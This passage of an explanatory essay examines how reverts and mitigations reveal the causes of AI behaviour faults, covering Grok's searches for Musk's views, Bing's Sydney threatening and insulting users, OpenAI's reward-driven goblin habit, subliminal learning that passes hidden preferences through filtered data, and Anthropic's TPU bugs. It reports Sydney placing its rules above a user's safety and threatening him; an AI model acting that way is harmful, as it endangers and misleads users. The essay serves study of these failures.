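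Grok 4.3 also shifted towards the user's view on climate change. It scored 9.64 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user revealed no opinion, but averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics, while four of the other systems hardly changed. It condemned Nazism as firmly when the user was sympathetic to it as when the user was neutral. If Grok 3 had a similar tendency to agree with users, an instruction to reflect the tone of a post could have strengthened it. But Grok 4.3 is a different model, tested a year later and presumably without the three lines, so its firmness about Nazism and its flexibility about pizza are equally weak evidence about Grok 3.

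Timoneda also tested Grok 3 in February 2026, so outsiders could still have tried the three lines on it seven months after the incident. By the time his paper appeared in September, outsiders could no longer query that model. Only xAI could now run the test, and only if it has kept the weights and the full set of old instructions.

### New lines for Grok 4

Soon afterwards, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before giving its view on a controversial subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a user who asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's log included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the events of July 8 and answered "MechaHitler".

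Grok had the same problem as the insulting chatbot that finds articles about itself, because what people had written about the effects of the old instructions remained after those instructions were deleted.

For Grok 4, xAI had no earlier public configuration to restore, because the model had been out for only a few days and had behaved this way from the start. Instead, xAI added new text to the prompt. Willison records that in one new line, xAI told Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI told it to avoid searching for outside sources about its own identity and not to trust them. These additions were compensating mitigations, and xAI used the word "mitigate" for them.

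The first new line would probably have reduced the searches for Musk's views, whatever their cause. According to xAI, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for its maker's. Willison had similarly suggested that Grok could use its knowledge of who owned xAI to infer whose views to consult. But training might also have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk.

Grok's responses to different questions are better evidence. According to The Decoder, Grok gave a more detailed answer with a range of sources when a question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you". It also didn't look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. The weights and system prompt were the same in these comparisons, so they suggest that the trigger was being asked for its own opinion on a controversial subject. They don't show why Grok responded to such questions by searching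 for Musk's views. xAI evidently didn't consider the prompt a complete fix, because a note in it said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

The cause of the surname answer is clearer, though not because of the fix. Grok's answer matched a meme on the web, and xAI identified the search that had found it. The new instruction both banned such searches and told Grok to rely on its existing information about its identity, so its success doesn't show which part was responsible. A better test would have been to turn off web search, leave the prompt unchanged and ask for the surname again. If the name disappeared, it had depended on the search; otherwise it was in the weights or elsewhere in Grok's input.

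## What did Bing's conversation limits show about Sydney?

Microsoft had faced the same difficulty more than two years before xAI did with Grok 4. On February 7, 2023, it opened a chatbot inside its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. Within days, some of them published conversations in which the chatbot argued with them, threatened them or wrote that it was sad and scared. The product was new, so Microsoft had no earlier version to restore. Instead, it limited the length of conversations, then raised the limit in steps until June.

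In the best-known conversation, on Valentine's Day, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married, as Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. The exchange lasted about two hours and about 10,000 words, according to The Ringer's *Bing chatbot gone wild* (2023).

### Microsoft's diagnosis

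Microsoft published its explanation on the evening of February 15, the day before Roose's article came out, according to GeekWire. Microsoft had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. It gave two reasons. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took so much prompting that most people would never see it.

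Mikhail Parakhin, then one of the executives in charge of Bing, later said that if a user kept writing very rude or strange messages, the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next message instead of replying (quoted in Willison, 2023, *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*).

The limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day took effect on February 17, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the previous conversation from the model's input.

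To explain the limit of 5 turns, Microsoft cited usage data showing that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The diagnosis did not require a limit that low, since a limit of 14 would have prevented trouble that began at about 15 questions. A wide margin is sensible when the aim is to stop harm, but it makes the limit a poorer test of the diagnosis, because it also stops problems that take only six turns to develop.

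### Four explanations with the same prediction

Other people blamed users who set out to provoke the chatbot, or Microsoft for releasing a model without enough post-training. Willison suggested the second explanation in *Bing* (2023), a collection of the strangest conversations. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, had been public since November without producing anything similar. A leaked copy of Bing's instructions made him suspect that Microsoft had relied on a prompt instead of such training.

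A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* similarly argued that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4 that had learned from sample dialogues but not from human feedback, and that the web pages it found made its behaviour still less predictable. The commenter later declared the theory confirmed. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's description of its safety measures, does confirm that Bing used GPT-4. The LessWrong discussion also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". This is good evidence that the training was incomplete, but weaker evidence that the missing training caused the hostility.

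Participants in the discussion also disagreed about how much users had provoked the hostility. One thought that most of the published prompts resembled what people say when they want to upset someone without being openly aggressive. Another argued that the same prompts would not make ChatGPT or Claude respond similarly, so most of the hostility had to come from Bing's model or its instructions.

All four explanations predict fewer disturbing transcripts under a 5-turn limit. If long conversations confuse the model, the limit keeps them short. If the model copies the user's tone, it has fewer messages to copy. If people provoke it, they get only five attempts before they have to start again.

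Poor post-training could make the model misbehave at any point in a conversation, but a shorter conversation would still give it fewer opportunities. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of being disturbing, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one disturbing reply is then about 39% in a conversation of 50 turns and about 5% in a conversation of 5 turns. Users who spread their 50 turns over ten sessions would, on average, see just as many disturbing replies, but no session would be long enough to produce a two-hour transcript that a newspaper could print.

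Someone who considered the four explanations equally likely would therefore have learned almost nothing about the cause from the limit's success. If the chance of a visible improvement was 95% under the long-conversation explanation, 90% under both copied tone and provocation, and 85% under poor post-training, the probabilities of the four explanations would move from 25% each to about 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%.

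More than one of the explanations may be true. Long conversations, copied tone and provocation are possible triggers, and Parakhin's account combines all three. Poor post-training would explain the underlying disposition. Of the four, only poor post-training could easily explain why Bing misbehaved when ChatGPT did not, since ChatGPT's users presumably had long and provocative conversations too. But Bing also had a different prompt and could search the web, so the comparison does not show that post-training made the difference.

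### Disturbing replies within five turns

The explanations do differ in what they predict about short conversations. If the model misbehaves only when a conversation is long, there should be no disturbing replies in the first five turns. If it copies the user's tone, such replies should follow hostile messages. If its post-training was poor, some disturbing replies should appear early and in answer to polite users.

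Willison reproduces enough of three conversations to allow a rough check of this. In the first, Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published Bing's hidden instructions, gave his name and asked Bing for its honest opinion of him. He also asked whether protecting its rules from him mattered more than not harming him. Bing searched the web, found his posts about the instructions and called him a potential threat. It wrote that its rules mattered more, but added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

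This was an answer to a single message. It was probably the first reply of the session, because it opened with "Hello, this is Bing", and the leaked instructions told Bing to introduce itself that way only at the beginning of a conversation. Neither a long conversation nor a rude user can easily explain the reply. The question did invite Bing to weigh its rules against his safety, but one polite message is not the "lot of prompting" that Microsoft described. The search may have contributed by showing Bing what he had written about it, and a limit on turns does not prevent that.

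In the second conversation, a user asked Bing to recall their previous session, and it produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out in the third turn, Bing wrote repeatedly that it did not know what had happened or what to do. In the fifth turn it wrote, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" The published exchange would have fitted within the limit.

The third conversation is better evidence for the limit. A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film had not come out. Bing wrote "You are wasting my time and yours" no earlier than the eighth turn, so a 5-turn limit would have ended the session first. The user had contradicted Bing several times but had not insulted it, which suggests that copying the user's tone does not fully explain Bing's reply.

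These transcripts show that disturbing replies did not require 15 questions, but longer conversations may still have made them much more common. People publish their strangest conversations, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happened. If 1 in 100,000 short sessions and 1 in 100 long ones went wrong, a million short sessions would still produce 10 disturbing transcripts, while 10,000 long ones would produce 100.

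Microsoft could have used its records from before the limit to estimate how often Sydney gave disturbing replies at each turn. A steep rise after the fifteenth turn would not have proved that length was the cause, because people who talk to a search engine for that long may be the ones trying to provoke it. Microsoft could have separated the effect of length from that of provocation by counting only conversations in which the user stayed polite and asked ordinary questions.

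### What changed while the limit rose

Raising the limit gave Microsoft another chance to test its diagnosis. If long conversations were responsible and nothing else had changed, disturbing replies should have returned once sessions could pass about 15 turns. The early increases were too small to test this. On March 7, Parakhin wrote that a limit of 8 turns "seems to be holding up fine" (OnMSFT, 2023), but 8 turns was still far below the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble.

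The 20-turn limit introduced later in March did exceed that length, but by then Microsoft had changed much more than the limit. The dates of the increases below come from Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) and two Neowin reports, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) and *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

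| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Other known changes at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Filters against talk of Bing's opinions and feelings |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | None known |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | New version of the prompt due |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | Choice of tone, labels for parts of the input, changes to "defensive or adversarial" replies |
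| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Further daily updates |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 | Further daily updates |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Not known |

Even the first improvement may not be due entirely to the limit, since the filters appeared on about the same day, according to Willison. Mollman reports that Bing now replied with some version of "I prefer not to continue this conversation" when someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney. This refusal could have cut off much of Roose's conversation no matter how many turns Microsoft had allowed him.

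Parakhin also called a new prompt, "Prompt v96", a prerequisite for raising the limit much further, and said it would change Bing's tone of voice and relax some constraints. While the limit was 6, Microsoft let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers, and reported that it had made replies seem less defensive or adversarial. If Bing stayed polite at 20 turns, any of these changes might have been the reason.

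The most informative change was a system of labels that helped the model distinguish the user's messages, search results and its own replies. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* takes the increase to 8 turns as a sign that the labels were working. The increase shows that Microsoft had become more confident, but not which change was responsible. However, the labels did target one proposed mechanism, the model's confusion about who had said what. If Microsoft had switched off the labels in a private copy of Bing, kept everything else the same and seen hostile replies return in long conversations, that would have been good evidence for Parakhin's account.

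Microsoft once lowered the limit by accident, from 8 turns back to 6 on March 6, and Parakhin apologised the next day. Comparing those two days might have isolated the effect of the limit, but turns 7 and 8 come too early in a conversation to test a diagnosis about sessions of 15 questions.

Microsoft could have made a better comparison by using its automated tests to put the same long conversations to each version of Bing. *The new Bing* describes how, in these tests, a program played the user, following templates for conversations that might go wrong, while GPT-4 graded the results for harmful content. For this comparison, the grading would have needed to cover hostility and despair too. Microsoft would also have needed to keep one set of conversations and one grading standard fixed, because it updated its measurements whenever the product changed.

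### No earlier version to restore

Reverting a change might have provided better evidence, but the chatbot had misbehaved since its launch. Microsoft released updates daily, so it could have gone back a few days, but only to another version from the same period of misbehaviour. It could also have removed the chatbot and restored ordinary Bing search, but it would have learned nothing about the cause from that.

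The closest thing to a baseline was an earlier chatbot, also called Sydney, which Microsoft began testing in India in late 2020. According to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), public tests began in a few countries in 2021. Parakhin wrote that this first version used a different model, Turing-Megatron, and that the version released in February 2023 used the best model OpenAI had produced. Going back to the first version would have changed the weights and probably much of the software. Even if it had behaved perfectly, the comparison could not have shown whether poor post-training or some other difference between the models caused the later misbehaviour.

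Sydney may also have misbehaved in those tests. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude when compared to a robot called Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, Sydney answered that nobody would listen and told the user, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman notes that Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble what testers saw in February. If the replies are authentic, the behaviour cannot have come from publicity around the launch or from users imitating famous screenshots. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange, so it is unclear which model wrote the replies.

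According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The support representative who answered the complaint had asked whether it was about Bing. The lack of complaints reaching the people in charge did not show that Sydney had behaved well that year, and restoring a version on that basis could have brought the same problem back.

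Microsoft's internal tests could not supply the missing comparison. In *The new Bing and Edge*, the notice that raised the limit to six turns, Microsoft explained that internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions. To find out whether post-training was responsible, Microsoft would have had to give the February model more post-training and test both versions in the same conversations, with the same prompt and no turn limit.

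## What if the change has already been trained into the model?

OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept the weights of the earlier version. Going back is harder when a company finds the cause late. By then it may have released several newer models that learned from the same faulty reward or data, and returning to a model from before the fault would discard every improvement since. The company may therefore prefer to correct the training and continue from the current weights. That removes the fault from future training, but the model may retain what it has already learned from it.

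### Old weights or new training

Suppose the insulting chatbot learned to insult people from a new reward signal that favoured witty put-downs, not from its prompt. The developer can truly revert the change by restoring the weights it saved before adding that signal. If it instead deletes the signal and keeps training the current weights, it has undone the change, but its effects may remain.

The simplified formula for the growth of flattery in GPT-4o shows why:

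change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × D.

Here p is the share of insulting answers, and D is how much higher they score than other answers. The new signal made D positive, so insults increased. If no other signal favours or penalises insults, deleting the new signal brings D back to zero, and p stops changing. Insults become rarer only if D is negative.

For larger changes, if every insult scores exactly D higher, each round of training multiplies the odds of an insult by e^(βD). If this factor is 3 and 0.1% of the chatbot's answers were originally insulting, about 2.6% are insulting after three rounds with the faulty signal.

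| What the developer does | Weights it starts from | Share of insults afterwards | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the saved weights | Old | 0.1% | Reversion |
| Restores the saved weights and trains again without the signal | Old | About 0.1% | Reversion, then new training |
| Deletes the signal and trains on | Current | About 2.6% | Undoes the change but not its effects |
| Deletes the signal and penalises insults | Current | Falls, wherever the insults came from | Partly a compensating mitigation |

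In real training, other rewards may favour courtesy, and new material can weaken an old habit by accident. But a habit can survive training meant to remove it, as one did in the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on harmless conversations to repair it.

If the insults continue after the developer deletes the reward signal, that is therefore weak evidence that the signal was harmless. With the invented figures used earlier, a failed revert would lower the probability that the change was responsible from 50% to 10%. But when the developer deletes a reward signal and continues training, the insults might have a 70% chance of continuing if the signal caused them and a 95% chance if it didn't. A failure would then lower the probability only from 50% to about 42%.

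Success would be much more informative. If the insults had a 30% chance of fading when the reward was responsible and a 5% chance when it was not, seeing them fade would raise the probability that the reward was responsible to about 86%. That holds only if the developer did nothing else that discourages insults.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes a harmless fault with this structure, in which the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1, but thinks the habit may have started earlier. No test score had dropped, so nothing pointed to a particular change.

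Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its answers asked the investigators to count those too. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed, and a rise of 175% can be small in absolute terms. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so afterwards.

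The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in one part of the product. ChatGPT's users could choose a personality, which gave the model extra instructions. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality called for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

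Users choose their own personality setting, which weakens this comparison. People who pick "Nerdy" may also ask more often about fantasy games, so some of the goblins may have come from their questions.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with either word. Since the answers were to the same task, users' interests can't explain the difference.

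However, an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Training on that reward would have increased the goblins either way, so the diagnosis still holds. The distinction matters more for the repair, because a new reward for playfulness could bring the goblins back. OpenAI could check whether the reward favoured the word itself by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again.

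OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, so neither comparison explained why goblins also appeared in answers without it. The company therefore tracked the rate of mentions during training, both with the prompt and without it. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, using invented figures, if the rate rose from 2% to 8% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.025% to 0.1% without it. Because OpenAI chose the prompts, users' choice of personality cannot explain why the two rates rose together.

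OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. Some other part of the training could also have raised both rates. OpenAI would have had to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward to tell these explanations apart, and it reported no such experiment. Still, the reward audit makes OpenAI's explanation clearly more plausible than an unidentified alternative.

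The reward can't explain why the model first used a goblin metaphor. In the formula, p × (1 − p) is zero when p is zero, so a reward can't increase an answer the model never gives. The model must already have used such metaphors occasionally, presumably because they occur in the text it learned to write from.

### How the habit got into the next model

OpenAI also described how the habit could outlast the reward. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next round of fine-tuning teaches the habit again. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

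Imitation alone should not strengthen the habit, because a model trained on a representative sample of its own answers should, on average, mention goblins about as often as before. The rate would rise if the developer kept the most playful answers as examples, or if it mixed answers written under the Nerdy prompt into training for ordinary conversation. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with either, but the company did not say how it selected the examples.

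Restoring old weights may not be enough if such data is still in storage. A developer who restores a model from before the Nerdy reward and then trains it on the same examples would teach it to mention goblins again. The examples preserve the reward's effects outside the model, much as Grok's "MechaHitler" posts remained on the web after xAI removed the instructions behind them.

### What each fix showed

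After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI attributes the drop to this decision, and this is plausible because two-thirds of the mentions came from that personality. Suppose 100,000 responses had contained 300 mentions of goblins, 200 of them in the 2,500 Nerdy responses. If all the Nerdy users then switched to ordinary responses, which mention goblins less often, about 103 mentions would remain.

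This would be a large improvement without any change to the weights. It is good evidence that the Nerdy prompt triggered goblins in GPT-5.4, but the drop would have been the same whether the model learned the association from the reward or from fantasy novels.

OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, either before or after OpenAI retired the personality. By OpenAI's account, the personality was still to blame. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained the creatures. Someone who didn't know this might have ruled out the personality as the cause. Retiring it removed a trigger, but training had already produced a disposition to mention the creatures without that trigger.

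The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Each step would support a different conclusion if it worked alone. Removing the reward targets the suspected cause. Filtering the data should make goblins rarer even if they came from somewhere else, so it resembles a mitigation. If a later model never mentioned goblins after both steps, its developers could not tell from that alone whether the reward had mattered.

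There seems to be no published count of goblins for any model that OpenAI trained without the reward. The nearest thing is a general claim in Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) that two models from September 2026 use fewer "unusual turns of phrase" in technical conversations. That could include goblins, but it could equally refer to other habits. These models also differ from GPT-5.5 in many other ways.

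A proper count would have to cover more than goblins. If OpenAI filtered out the creatures it knew about but still rewarded playful metaphors, a new model might start overusing another animal, such as badgers. If the new model continued from GPT-5.5's weights, a few remaining mentions of goblins would be unsurprising and would hardly count against the diagnosis. They would be a much more serious problem for the diagnosis if OpenAI had started from weights that predated the reward and used only clean data.

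### A rule that users can remove

OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex. It was too late to change the model's training, so OpenAI suppressed the mentions by adding a rule to Codex's instructions. Willison (2026) quotes the rule: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The rule made an exception for creatures that were clearly relevant to the user's question.

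The rule became public before OpenAI had explained it, and it misled people about when the trouble had begun. According to Slashdot, the rule appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5 and not at all in those for earlier models, so the problem looked new. The company had measured the first increase five months earlier. A mitigation's date shows when a developer decided to act, which may be long after the behaviour started.

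The rule may not have worked completely, though the evidence is a few posts, which are not enough to tell how often it failed. PC Gamer mentions a user who said that GPT-5.5 kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins" after an update meant to stop it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports similar complaints from people who used the model through OpenClaw, a tool for running autonomous agents, but it is unclear whether those agents received Codex's instructions.

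Even if the instruction not to mention goblins had worked every time, that would have been little evidence about the cause, because such an instruction can work whatever makes the model mention them. OpenAI based its diagnosis on three comparisons, which would be just as informative if it had never written the instruction. It compared Nerdy responses with other responses, the reward's scores for answers with and without creatures, and the trend in training with and without the prompt.

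The rule is more useful as evidence when someone removes it. OpenAI published a short command for users who wanted "to let the creatures run free". It copies the instructions for GPT-5.5, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the remaining instructions. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex can therefore run an ablation on a commercial product, which outsiders could not do with Grok's old instructions or Bing's turn limit.

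A user could give Codex the same 200 programming questions with and without the rule, then count the creatures mentioned in the answers. If there were 2 with the rule and 30 without it, the rule was suppressing a habit that GPT-5.5 still had. If there were none in either case, the questions might not be the kind that lead the model to mention goblins. Comparing the two sets of instructions beforehand would show whether the command had also deleted another instruction on the same line as the rule.

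This test measures the rule's effect, but it doesn't show whether the goblins came from the Nerdy reward, because the weights are the same in both versions. It also doesn't show that the weights alone are responsible, because Codex's other instructions remain. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes one that tells the model to match its tone to its personality, and OpenAI called Codex "quite nerdy". A user could learn more by asking GPT-5.5 the same questions outside Codex, without any of these instructions. If the goblins were just as common there, Codex's prompt would not be needed to explain them.

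### Can a filter remove a habit from training data?

OpenAI's data filter works only if the goblin habit is in the examples that contain creature words. Experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, give some reason to doubt that removing examples with visible signs of a habit is always enough.

In these experiments, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as the cat, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then train a "student", which starts from the same weights as the teacher, to produce the remaining answers without showing it the instruction. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues reliably found that the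 preference passed to the student in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, it passed for only four animals: the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers train the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they let all of the student's weights change, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a restricted correction to them. With the most restricted correction, of rank 1, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

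The 87% is a best case, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, that produced the strongest preference in each set-up. But the results differed greatly even though the data and the starting model were the same. A developer who trained a student in the first way might have declared the data clean, even though training in the second way would have produced a model with a strong preference for cats.

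Nief and colleagues concluded that the whole effect was an artefact of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this. With 500,000 different number sequences instead of 25,800, they found strong transfer even when they trained all the weights. Their students could therefore acquire the preference without LoRA, but needed far more data to do so.

The prompt used during the final questions also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt. In their strongest result with that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the questions included the same prompt, and in 12.9% without it. They report a rate of 8.9% for the model before training, so a company that checked this student without its usual prompt would have missed most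 of the effect.

These experiments have narrower implications than the idea of traits hidden in random numbers may suggest. The traits are mostly simple preferences, and the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. Transfer failed altogether for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans.

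Number sequences are also unlike the conversations in OpenAI's fine-tuning data. Feng and colleagues describe a related set-up that comes closer, called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. Researchers remove every answer that mentions the favoured subject, using fixed rules and another model that has been told what to look for. Student models trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference.

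Those answers still contain some signs of the bias, but a filter that examines one answer at a time can miss a pattern that is visible across thousands of them. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) turned the filtered answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted the equivalent numbers for clean answers, and compared the difference with a wide range of topics. This method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which model had been the teacher and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

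Nobody has shown that goblins spread in this way. OpenAI's models learned the habit from a reward rather than an instruction, and answers from goblin-prone models may have made up only part of the later training data. But if a later model still mentioned goblins after OpenAI had filtered out every creature word, the old answers might still have contributed. To test that, OpenAI could replace the remaining answers with new ones from a model that predated the habit, and train from the same starting weights.

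## When does a revert mislead?

A clean revert that works is good evidence that the undone change made a difference, but the fault may have been elsewhere. When a revert doesn't work, the change may still have been harmful. Engineers can therefore misjudge a change either way, even if they restored the old configuration exactly and measured the behaviour carefully. Both mistakes were possible in Anthropic's incidents of August 2025 and spring 2026.

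### A workaround that hid two bugs

To avoid nonsense, Claude picks each token (a word or part of a word) from only the most likely ones, typically those with a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that the software on TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which the model should always choose that token. The engineers added a workaround.

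They later traced the loss to rounding. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the chips' compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009, for example, are equal in the 16-bit format but different in the 32-bit one. Steps that should have identified the same token as most likely could therefore identify different ones, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out.

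In late August 2025 Anthropic released a rewrite that removed this mismatch. It also removed the December workaround, because the engineers believed they had fixed the fault that made it necessary. Claude Haiku 3.5 then began to give worse answers. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast search for the likeliest tokens. This search should make mistakes only about very unlikely tokens, where they hardly matter, but for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) it returned completely wrong results.

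| Period | Rounding mismatch | Approximate top-k bug | Workaround | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the workaround of December 2024 | Present | Probably present | Absent | Occasionally lost |
| December 2024 to late August 2025 | Present | Present | Present | Kept, as far as anyone noticed |
| After the rewrite | Repaired | Present | Removed | Sometimes lost |
| After the rollback | Presumably present again | Present | Restored | Kept, as far as anyone noticed |
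| After the switch to an exact search | Repaired | Bypassed | Not needed | Kept |

The rewrite made Haiku 3.5's answers noticeably worse, but it did so by removing a protection. Similarly, if a household mends a leaking roof and takes away the bucket, water from a second leak may reach the floor. Putting the bucket back keeps the floor dry, but that doesn't show that mending the roof caused the second leak. Anthropic's rollback presumably also brought back the rounding mismatch, so the restored configuration behaved better than the rewrite even though it contained two faults instead of one.

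An engineer who knew only that the rollback had worked could not have told whether the new code had a bug of its own or had uncovered an old one, because the rollback was equally likely to work in either case. If they assumed the new code had its own bug, they would have searched it for a mistake that wasn't there. They could have tested that assumption by putting only the workaround back into the new code, but the result would have been ambiguous, because the workaround had already hidden two different bugs and might have hidden a third in the new code.

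Anthropic's engineers located the bug with a short program that gave wrong search results on TPUs but correct results on an ordinary processor. This is Mill's method of difference, where the circumstance that changed was the type of processor. The comparison suggested that the fault was in how the compiler had translated the search for TPUs, not in the logic of Anthropic's code.

Further reverts would have been a poor way to find the bug, because whether it appeared could depend on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran before or after the search and whether debugging tools were on. An engineer who switched those tools on and saw the failure disappear would have found a working fix but learned little about the cause.

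Anthropic finally replaced the approximate search with an exact one and ran more of the steps at 32-bit precision. It had chosen the approximation for speed, but the exact search no longer slowed the system down much. This was a compensating mitigation for the compiler bug, which was still there when Anthropic stopped using the operation that exposed it. The compiler's engineers were working on a separate repair.

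The reproduction showed that the bug was real, but not which models it had harmed. Anthropic rolled back the rewrite for Opus 3 on September 12 because users had reported problems that the bug could explain. It also rolled back the rewrite for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, but the engineers had never reproduced the failure on that model, so they had nothing to compare.

Users' complaints could not show whether the rewrite had harmed Sonnet 4. It was also the only model exposed to both of Anthropic's other bugs at the time, one that misrouted requests and a misconfiguration that put Thai characters into English answers. Anthropic undid the misconfiguration on September 2 and began to fix the routing on September 4, so complaints about Sonnet 4 should have fallen in September either way.

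### Complaints that outlast a fix

When several faults are active at once, a revert that fixes one can seem to have failed. By August 28, 2025, Anthropic had rolled back a faulty update for Opus 4.1, according to a status notice that Willison quotes. On August 29, negative reports about Claude spiked because the load-balancing change had begun sending many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anyone who judged the rollback by the volume of complaints would have thought it hadn't worked.

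Claude Code's troubles in the spring of 2026 lasted longer. Anthropic identified three changes and ended their effects on April 7, 10 and 20.

| Period in 2026 | Lower default for reasoning effort | Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | Word limit in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to March 25 | Active | – | – |
| March 26 to April 7 | Active | Active | – |
| April 7 to April 10 | – | Active | – |
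| April 10 to April 16 | – | – | – |
| April 16 to April 20 | – | – | Active |

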